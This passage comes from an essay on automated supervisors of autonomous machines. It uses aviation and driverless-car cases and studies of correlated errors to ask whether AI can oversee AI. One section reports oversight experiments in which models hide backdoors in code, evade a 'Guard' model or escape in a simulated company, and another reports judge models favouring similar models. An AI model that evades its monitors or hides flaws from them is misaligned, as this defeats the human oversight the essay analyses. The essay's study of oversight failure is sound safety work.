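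Another Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor told NOWnews that people shouldn't assume the system would have saved the plane. Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer, so it wouldn't have worked if that computer had failed.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking gives better evidence because millions of cars with it can be compared with millions of similar cars without it. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, studied their crash rates in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). She used police reports from 22 states between 2010 and 2014 to compare cars of the same models with and without the optional equipment. Cars that only warned the driver ran into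 the back of other vehicles 27 per cent less often than cars without the equipment, and cars that also braked by themselves 50 per cent less often.

This is close to a direct test of the second and third premises, because the main difference between the two systems is whether a person has to respond. Buyers of the optional equipment may have been more careful drivers, though that could have affected both figures. In 2025 a partnership of car makers and NHTSA reported a similar reduction of 49 per cent, from a much larger set of vehicles. It found that the systems had improved, with the reduction rising from 46 per cent for 2015–17 models to 52 per cent for 2021–23 models.

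Cicchino's study also found that other vehicles ran into the back of cars with warnings and automatic braking 20 per cent more often, perhaps because the driver behind had less time to react to a sudden stop. The systems are less effective at preventing crashes with pedestrians. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced these crashes by about 27 per cent overall, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

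### Crash data from driverless fleets

Data from driverless fleets combine the effects of the driving software, its safety checks, the remote staff and the company's choice of streets, so they don't measure the effect of a supervisor alone.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer in which pedestrians were hurt. Waymo later reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles up to September 2025. The company produced both comparisons, but the underlying crash reports are public because US regulators require companies to file them. The estimates for human drivers are less certain because people don't report every minor crash and Waymo's staff had to adjust for the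 missing ones.

The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes that Tesla had reported from its Austin robotaxi service between June 2025 and mid-January 2026. Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which would mean one crash every 57,000 miles, usually with an employee on board to intervene. That looks much worse than Waymo's record, but it can't fairly be compared with Waymo's injury rates because Tesla's total includes minor bumps and crashes that other drivers may have caused. Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders can't tell which ones those are.

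Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. US drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 127 million miles would produce only one or two at the human rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than people. They estimate that proving this by driving would take 30 billion miles, and say that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's fleet would need about 144 years to drive that far at the four million miles a week it reported in early 2026. The researchers therefore argue for formal rules like theirs, which engineers can check without driving. But a proof covers only the situations in its model, and crash data can reveal situations the designers left out.

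### Überlingen: two instructions for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells its crew to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions. The timeline comes from the 2004 report by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU.

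| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend quickly |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS's instructions |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
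| 0 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his conflict warning system, and he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. If both crews had followed TCAS, or if neither aircraft had carried it and only the Tupolev had descended, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. They crashed because a person and a machine were directing the same aircraft without a clear rule about which had priority.

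The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS's instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is following a TCAS instruction must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

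The rule is sensible because TCAS measures the other aircraft's position about once a second and coordinates with it, whereas a controller's radar updates more slowly and the controller needs several seconds to speak. The crew can still refuse a TCAS instruction because of something TCAS doesn't take into account, such as a mountain or an engine failure.

TCAS can't help with a hazard it has no data on, and the same is true of automatic supervisors on the ground. On 22 March 2026 a fire truck drove in front of a landing aircraft at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died. According to AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes*, the airport's automatic runway monitor gave no alert because vehicles were moving close together near the runway. The truck also had no transponder to report its exact position. The controller had cleared it to cross only about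 12 seconds before the aircraft touched down.

### The 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

A rule that pilots must obey automation would have been disastrous on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as regulators required. It used one of the aircraft's two sensors of this type at a time and did not compare their readings.

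On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with switches on his control column, and MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds after he stopped. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

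The crews could have cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals. According to a 2020 investigation by a US House committee, Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to unexpected activation within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The safeguard against a faulty automatic function was therefore a person with very little time to understand what was happening, a weakness that automatic supervisors are supposed to avoid.

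Boeing's later software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counteract it by pulling on the column. Comparing two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe response is to do nothing and tell the crew. That is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it, but a driverless car whose two sensors disagree about a pedestrian can't safely ignore both.

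Auto GCAS follows a similar principle. Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose last. Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed, and the pilot can override it or turn it off.

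### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A supervisor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly detects an emergency in 0.1 per cent of them, it intervenes needlessly 36 times an hour. If the car meets a real emergency once in 1,000 hours, there are 36,000 false alarms for every real one. The supervisor would need an error rate of one in 36 million checks to average one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

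Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive checks in a row, but errors usually aren't independent, which limits the benefit. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably look like one in the next. If errors were independent, requiring three positive checks would cut needless interventions to about one in 28,000 hours. The real improvement would be much smaller. The two extra checks would take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was a longer version of this remedy.

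False alarms can cause harm, as when a car brakes hard in front of a lorry for no reason. NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas in February 2022 after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. False alarms also lead people to turn a supervisor off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots disable it.

The Air Force therefore measured how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started an automatic recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their responses, engineers counted a recovery as necessary if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives less protection.

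The right balance depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because passengers lose only a few seconds. Emergency braking is closer to the F-16 when a car is on a motorway, and closer to the lift when it is moving at walking pace in a car park.

### When stopping is dangerous

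Simplex needs a backup that ends in a safe state, usually a stop for a car. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup may fly it in circles at a safe height. Stopping may also put a car in more danger, for example on a level crossing, beside a fire or just beyond a blind bend. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want engineers to check that a recovery doesn't create a different hazard, such as flying an aeroplane into the ground to avoid a mid-air collision.

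Moving a stopped car out of the way isn't always safe either. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

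Pulling over would have been right after an ordinary side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A designer can give the supervisor several backups, such as stopping at once, pulling over or continuing slowly to the next exit. But to choose between them, the supervisor has to recognise what is under, behind and around the car. That takes much of the same complicated perception that made the primary controller hard to trust.

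## Whether AI can oversee AI without circularity

A supervisor that has to recognise a person under a car needs a learned model, and distrust of learned models is why people wanted a supervisor in the first place. The circularity objection turns this into an argument:

1. An AI system needs an overseer because nobody fully understands how it works and it sometimes makes mistakes.
2. People are too slow to oversee it, so the overseer must be another AI system.
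3. Nobody fully understands how the overseer works either, and it also makes mistakes.
4. The overseer therefore needs an overseer for the same reason, and so on without end.

The objection combines the endless regress in the last step with a practical worry that two similar systems may make the same mistakes at the same time. If they do, even a long line of overseers adds little.

### Where the regress stops

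A chain of AI overseers can end even though each one makes mistakes, as chains of human overseers do. Auditors check companies, regulators check auditors, and the chain ends when people accept the remaining risk. Suppose driving software makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 100 difficult situations, and its supervisor misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. Harm then follows in 1 of 10,000 difficult situations. A second supervisor that misses 1 in 100 of the mistakes the first one missed would reduce that to 1 in a million. If people accept that rate, they don't need a third supervisor.

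The chain of overseers also ends if it reaches a device that engineers can check without AI. A protective relay, for example, doesn't need an AI overseer because its makers can test it across its whole operating range.

In his SiliconANGLE article, Kazim answers the charge of circularity by keeping the overseeing AI separate from the AI it oversees and logging every action for inspection. This separation prevents literal self-monitoring, but the two systems can still have the same blind spot, in which case the overseer's log would record a mistake as normal operation.

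The calculation above assumed that the supervisor misses 1 in 100 of the mistakes the driving software actually makes. If both systems overlook pedestrians in dark clothes, the supervisor will miss far more than that, even if it does very well on a general test.

### When a fixed rule is not enough

Engineers could avoid the problem if every supervisor were a simple fixed rule. A computer can apply a rule such as "Stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing" almost instantly, but only after it has determined whether there is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing. It has to work out both from camera data that gives only the brightness and colour of millions of points.

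An engineer might write a program that defines a school bus as a yellow vehicle more than six metres long with flashing red lights near the roof. The program would then have to find the edges of the vehicle in the picture, tell yellow from white at sunset, and distinguish a flashing lamp from a steady one that passing cars keep hiding. Each of these tasks needs more rules and exceptions. Engineers use learned models to recognize objects because nobody has managed to write a complete list of these rules.

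The Waymo car in Austin had stopped for the school bus and asked a person whether the bus's signals were active. An automated supervisor enforcing school bus laws would have needed the same information. If it got this from the driving software, it would inherit any mistake the software made, and if it determined it from the camera images, it would need a learned model of its own.

"Never fire at a civilian" is even harder to enforce. No sensor measures whether someone is a civilian, because that depends on what the person is doing and on legal definitions that experts dispute. Detecting a rifle does not settle the question, since a farmer may carry one and a soldier may be carrying a shovel instead. In both examples the rule is short, but checking compliance is difficult for the same reasons the task is.

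### How often two components fail together

If one component fails with probability p and another with probability q, the chance that both fail in the same situation is:

P(both fail) = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the two components' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the components always fail together. The table assumes that each component fails 1 per cent of the time.

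| Correlation | Both fail | Compared with independence | Share of the system's failures that the supervisor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | – | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 11 times | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 | 31 times | 31% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the supervisor still catches 69 per cent of the failures, which makes it well worth having. But a company that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the number of accidents by a factor of 31. The error grows as the components improve. If each fails only once in 1,000 situations, the same correlation makes joint failures about 300 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent.

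Failures can be correlated even if the two components have nothing in common. Suppose 5 per cent of scenes are dark and rainy, and each component independently misses a pedestrian in one in five of these but works perfectly in all other scenes. Each then fails in 1 per cent of all scenes. Both fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the dark and rainy scenes, which is 0.2 per cent of all scenes. This is 20 times the rate expected if failures were independent across all scenes, only because the same scenes are hard for both.

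Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in 1985, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software:

chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when one system tends to miss mistakes in the same situations where the other tends to make them. In the rain example it is 0.19 per cent, which accounts for almost all the joint failures. Ghanem expects it to be larger when both systems come from the same model or training data. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw does so because it rates the flawed version as likely to be right, so it also tends to approve the flaw when it checks the work.

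The covariance can also be negative. If one component failed only in the rain and the other only in low sun, they would never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers studied shared errors long before anyone proposed that AI should oversee AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

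Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate about the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

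The programs failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that they failed independently. They limited this conclusion to the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating Knight and Leveson's claims. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

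Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which use language models to write and correct programs. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. More than half of those 48 made no mistakes on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

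Many programs made the same mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. For example, a triangle 10 units long and 1 unit high, with its top above the middle of its base, fits inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through its corners has a radius of 13. Programs written by agents from different companies still shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs had at least one failure, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

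Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Many of the shared failures remained. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three members were wrong each time.

The result also holds for programs unrelated to missiles or geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30 per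 cent of that expected from independent failures. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

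This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it isn't the correlation in the formula above, but it matters for a supervisor that works by comparing answers. Suppose the driving software and the supervisor are both wrong in 100 scenes. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 of them, the comparison raises an alarm in only 40.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair from two companies with no known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. If one had supervised the other, comparing their answers would have caught almost none of these errors.

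Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will be counted as making the same error. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key would affect them most and could explain part of the trend.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance:

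similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that each get 90 per cent of questions right would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. When two models have equal error rates, this number equals r in the formula for joint failure. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use each model's confidence.

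Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to questions from a hard exam, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after accounting for the judged models' accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71 per cent correct and a rival 67 per cent, although the rival had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

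Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also fails a right answer to a question it would have got wrong, so it underrates stronger models. A supervisor in a car could do the same, by approving mistakes it shares with the driving software and braking when only the driving software has understood the scene.

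Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them. The study found a correlation but did not establish its cause, and it covers only exam questions and models that are now old. The 2026 coding experiments found shared failures in much newer models, but neither they nor the exam studies tested models that drive cars. These results are a reason to measure shared errors in driving systems, but they cannot show how large those errors are.

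### Weaker overseers of stronger systems

The supervisor in a car may also be less capable than the system it checks. Researchers call the general problem of supervising a more capable system "scalable oversight". In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult tasks than either the assistant alone or people without it. But chatting with an assistant is far too slow for overseeing systems that act faster than people can intervene.

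Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, removed the people and had models play against each other. A "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini" that was trying to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general ability were 400 points above that of the first Guard:

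| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Allowing for chance, the figure for Debate is barely better than the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

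These estimates already include the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain uses the regress from the objection as a method. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and adding steps helps only if the task favours the overseer, and then only up to a point. If a game gives the overseer no advantage when both players are equally able, a single overseer succeeds 9 per cent of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24 per cent of the time each, or 6 per cent together. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent and three steps 56 per cent.

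The percentages come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to simplified games and extended to stronger players. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which shared errors would violate. Driving software isn't trying to outwit its supervisor, so a car's supervisor could do far better than 10 per cent. The results show that successful oversight depends on the task as well as the size of the gap.

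### What changes at the edge

A supervisor in a data centre can run on its own computers with its own power supply. At the edge, inside a car or drone, it often shares parts with the system it checks. If a shared part fails with probability c and its failure disables both, then:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × p × q

If p and q are each 1 per cent and mud blinds the shared camera in 1 scene in 1,000, both systems fail in about 1 scene in 900. Even a perfect model using that camera could not bring the rate below 1 in 1,000. A second camera removes this limit only if the same splash of mud doesn't cover both.

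A shared power supply has the same effect unless losing power is safe. Many lorries have spring brakes that engage when air pressure drops, so a leak stops the vehicle. A drone has no equivalent, because it falls when it loses power.

Computing power is also scarce. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the driving software and its supervisor share one processor and the driving software needs 25 of those milliseconds, the supervisor has 8, so it must be a smaller model or skip some pictures. A common way to make a small model is to train it to imitate a large one, but if the large one is the driving software, the supervisor learns its mistakes too. Giving the supervisor its own processor avoids the need to share, but adds cost, weight and power use, which are easier to accommodate in a lorry than in a small drone.

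A supervisor on board the machine could send hard cases to a larger model elsewhere, but only if the link works and there is enough time. The signal's round trip uses some of that time, and the link is likely to fail when many machines need it at once, as experts suspected happened in the San Francisco power cut. The on-board supervisor therefore has to be good enough to work alone, with the remote model only as a supplement.

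Updates may arrive late or reach only one of the two systems. Suppose a company retrains its driving software to recognise a new type of school bus, but a car that was out of contact overnight receives the new driving software without the matching update to its supervisor. The supervisor may then brake for no reason or miss a mistake that only the new software makes. Knight Capital's losses began with a similar mismatch between servers. Carmakers can program a car not to drive unless its two versions are a combination they have tested.

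Finally, people can physically interfere with the machine and its surroundings. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research model misread it as a speed limit sign in 85 per cent of the frames. Ghanem cites work showing that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. A single set of strips might therefore fool both the driving software and a supervisor that uses a similar camera model. The strips would not affect a stored map that records a stop sign at that corner.

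### Four ways out of the circle

Defenders of automated oversight have four replies to the circularity objection. Checking a system's work can be easier than doing it; the overseer can be simple enough to verify; it can be built and trained differently from the system it oversees; and people can audit its work later, at their own pace. How much each helps depends on the task.

| What needs checking | What can check it |
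|---|---|
| Speed, distance or position against a limit | A formula that engineers can verify |
| Whether a planned path crosses a detected object | A short program that tests one path |
| Whether anything solid is in the road | A second sensor of a different type |
| Whether a school bus's signals are active | Another learned model, with some shared errors |
| Whether a person is a civilian | No reliable automatic check |
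| Whether a fleet keeps making the same mistake | People who review its records |

**Checking can be easier than acting.** A driving program may compare thousands of possible paths before choosing one, while a supervisor only has to test whether that path passes too close to something. Software repairs can also be easier to check than to make, because a computer can run the repaired program to test whether it still crashes. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 DARPA competition, programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found.

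The advantage disappears when the difficult part is recognition. Confirming that a bus's signals are off is about as hard as noticing that they are on. But a supervisor can sometimes use an easier check. In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, but a supervisor that checked only whether something solid was moving towards the car's path would not have needed to classify her. It would also brake for some harmless objects. In Austin the car was already stationary, so a supervisor could have kept it there until the bus left, though this would have caused a delay.

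**The checker can be simple enough to verify.** People can then establish that it works without asking another AI, which ends the regress. The Simplex design and the formula for following distance both depend on this simplicity. A computer can test every combination of inputs to a rule with two inputs of 1,000 possible values each, because there are only a million. It can't test every possible grayscale image with a million pixels and 256 shades, because the number of such images is about 2.4 million digits long.

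Verification covers only what engineers wrote down. Ghanem cites seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. The proof still assumes that the hardware and some other software work correctly, and it can't show that the specification is right. A verified supervisor would let a car pass a school bus at a safe distance and speed if nobody had included school buses in its rules.

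**The checker can be built and trained differently.** The coding experiments partly support this, because mixing models gave better results than using one model several times. But the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they differ. Ghanem points out that companies train on much of the same public data and sometimes build on the same underlying model.

Sensors that use different physics are a better source of independence. Darkness blinds a camera but not radar, which sends out its own signal, so a car with both is less likely to miss a person at night. This approach works well for detecting an object but poorly for interpreting it, because radar cannot detect the colour of a lamp. Two models can also share an error if the people who label their training pictures follow the same guide. If the guide omits buses with folded stop arms and flashing lights,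 both models will learn the omission, whatever sensors they use.

**People can audit an AI supervisor's decisions afterward.** They have days instead of milliseconds, so they can find patterns, such as the supervisor often missing cyclists at dusk. Auditing suits mistakes that recur and do limited harm each time. It can't protect the first person harmed, and it rarely catches a failure that happens once in ten years.

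Human auditors can lose their independence too. Ghanem cites a study in which people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, and recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Adding more auditors also helps little if none of them can tell from a log why a car's software failed to respond to a cyclist. This is a milder version of a problem that Rost (2026) describes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost argues that institutional checks which normally work separately would weaken together if a superintelligent AI governed people, because every check depends on people's ability to oversee the AI.

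### Measuring independence

Instead of assuming that two systems are independent because different teams or companies built them, engineers can measure it. Ghanem proposes a "coincident-failure ratio":

ratio = share of the system's own mistakes that the checker misses ÷ share of other mistakes that it misses

A ratio of 1 means the checker is as good at catching this system's mistakes as other systems'. A ratio above 1 means the two share errors, and a ratio below 1 means the checker catches this system's mistakes more reliably than other systems'. In the earlier table, a correlation of 0.3 gives a ratio of about 31.

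For a car, the test might go like this:

1. Engineers collect 200 scenes in which the driving software made a dangerous mistake.
2. They collect another 200 scenes with dangerous mistakes from other sources, such as human drivers or unrelated software, matched for the type of hazard.
3. They run the supervisor on all 400, along with safe scenes to count false alarms.
4. If it misses 40 of the software's own mistakes and 10 of the others, the ratio is 20 per cent ÷ 5 per cent = 4.

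A company that had relied on the 5 per cent figure should then expect four times as many mistakes to get through. Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each type of fault, because a supervisor may err independently of the driving software on stationary objects but share its errors on cyclists. Engineers would need to repeat the test whenever either system changes. They should also keep the scenes secret and replace them from time to time, since someone who knows them could tune a system to pass.

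Measuring the ratio is more practical than waiting for accidents. To be 95 per cent confident that both systems fail together in no more than 1 scene in 10,000, engineers who pick scenes at random need about 30,000 scenes without a joint failure. If they start from known mistakes, they can detect a large overlap with a few hundred scenes. But they can only test kinds of mistake that somebody has already found or imagined.

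Such tests also can't establish the very low failure rates that some machines need. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at those rates. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. Showing that rate directly, with the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is as impractical as proving a driverless car safe by driving it billions of miles.

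Ghanem's proposal includes no new experiment, and it concerns software security, where people can often undo a mistake. Ghanem says machines acting in the physical world would need separate treatment because their mistakes are often irreversible. The ratio also doesn't determine how much overlap is acceptable. Ghanem leaves that decision to a named person who is accountable for the system. A ratio of 4 may be tolerable for a supervisor that only sorts security alerts. If the supervisor has to notice children, the accountable person could require a second type of sensor, or keep the cars away from schools until the ratio comes down.

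## What high-level human oversight can and cannot do

A manager can protect children by keeping driverless cars away from schools, without having to react when a child steps into the road. This kind of high-level oversight suits people because they can take hours, weeks or years over it. But because it is slow, it usually prevents later accidents rather than one that is about to happen.

### From minutes to years

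People begin overseeing a machine before it goes into service, by choosing its goals and limits, testing it and approving its release. Once it is running, they can correct it in several ways, some much faster than others.

| Time needed | What people do | What this can correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Suspend the service or shut machines down | A failure that is still spreading | Waymo withdrew its San Francisco cars during the 2025 power cut |
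| Hours to days | Narrow the limits on places, speeds or times | A fault that appears in known conditions, even if nobody knows its cause | Waymo stopped freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones |
| Weeks | Watch crash rates and complaints, investigate, and repair the software | A fault whose cause engineers can find | Waymo changed how its cars respond to school buses |
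| Months | Retrain a model, recall a product, check whether a repair worked | A fault that survived the first repair | NHTSA reviewed Waymo's school bus recall |
| Years | Hold independent investigations and write new rules | The habits of a whole industry | Aviation authorities clarified the TCAS rule 16 months after Überlingen |

The faster measures require less knowledge. A manager can remove a street from the cars' map within a day without knowing why they malfunction there, but engineers usually have to find the cause before they can repair the software. However, avoiding a street leaves the fault in place and works only if people know where the fault appears. A repair can remove the fault everywhere at once, but it can also introduce a new one.

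The slowest oversight measures have the widest reach but may not be binding. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that the board has rated NHTSA's responses to several recommendations, some dating back to 2015, as unacceptable. He still thinks the investigations are worthwhile because they let other companies learn lessons that one company would otherwise keep secret.

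### The pre-authorised envelope

Some actions can't wait for human approval. For these, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set a "pre-authorised action envelope" in advance, listing what a machine may do immediately and within what bounds. An action belongs in the envelope if someone can reverse it within a time the organisation can tolerate. People audit these actions afterwards. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

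Audits of a sample find common mistakes much more easily than rare ones. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer examines 200 of them at random. If 1 action in 100 is a mistake, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If 1 in 10,000 is a mistake, the chance is 2 per cent.

Quarantining a computer fits the envelope well. A company might let its security software disconnect up to 20 office computers an hour, with a person approving any beyond that, and reconnect each one after an hour unless an analyst objects. Without the cap, an attacker who learned to trigger false alarms could make the software shut down the whole company. Ghanem would allow automatic isolation of an important machine only if the company had tested that it could restore the machine automatically. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 shows why, since withdrawing the faulty update did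 not restart the computers it had crashed.

Emergency braking doesn't fit the basic rule, because a car can release its brakes but nobody can undo a collision with the lorry behind. Applied literally, the rule would forbid the car to brake hard without permission, which would be absurd because hitting a pedestrian is irreversible too. Ghanem's more detailed criteria also allow an urgent action that people can't reverse, if something independent of the machine's own model can check it. Braking for a solid obstacle would qualify, because a simple formula can check the distance. The case would be weaker for braking because a learned model predicts that a child is about to run.

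Nobody can reverse a shot either. Phalanx might still qualify under the looser criteria if the crew limits when the gun is on, because a simple rule can check an incoming missile's speed and course and the crew has no time to approve each burst. A drone that chooses between soldiers and civilians would not qualify, because no reliable automatic check exists for that choice. Under Ghanem's criteria, such a drone could advise a person but not act.

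Ghanem wrote the scheme for software security and says that physical machines need separate treatment. One way to extend it is to compare the two possible mistakes:

act if p × harm from not acting > (1 − p) × harm from acting wrongly

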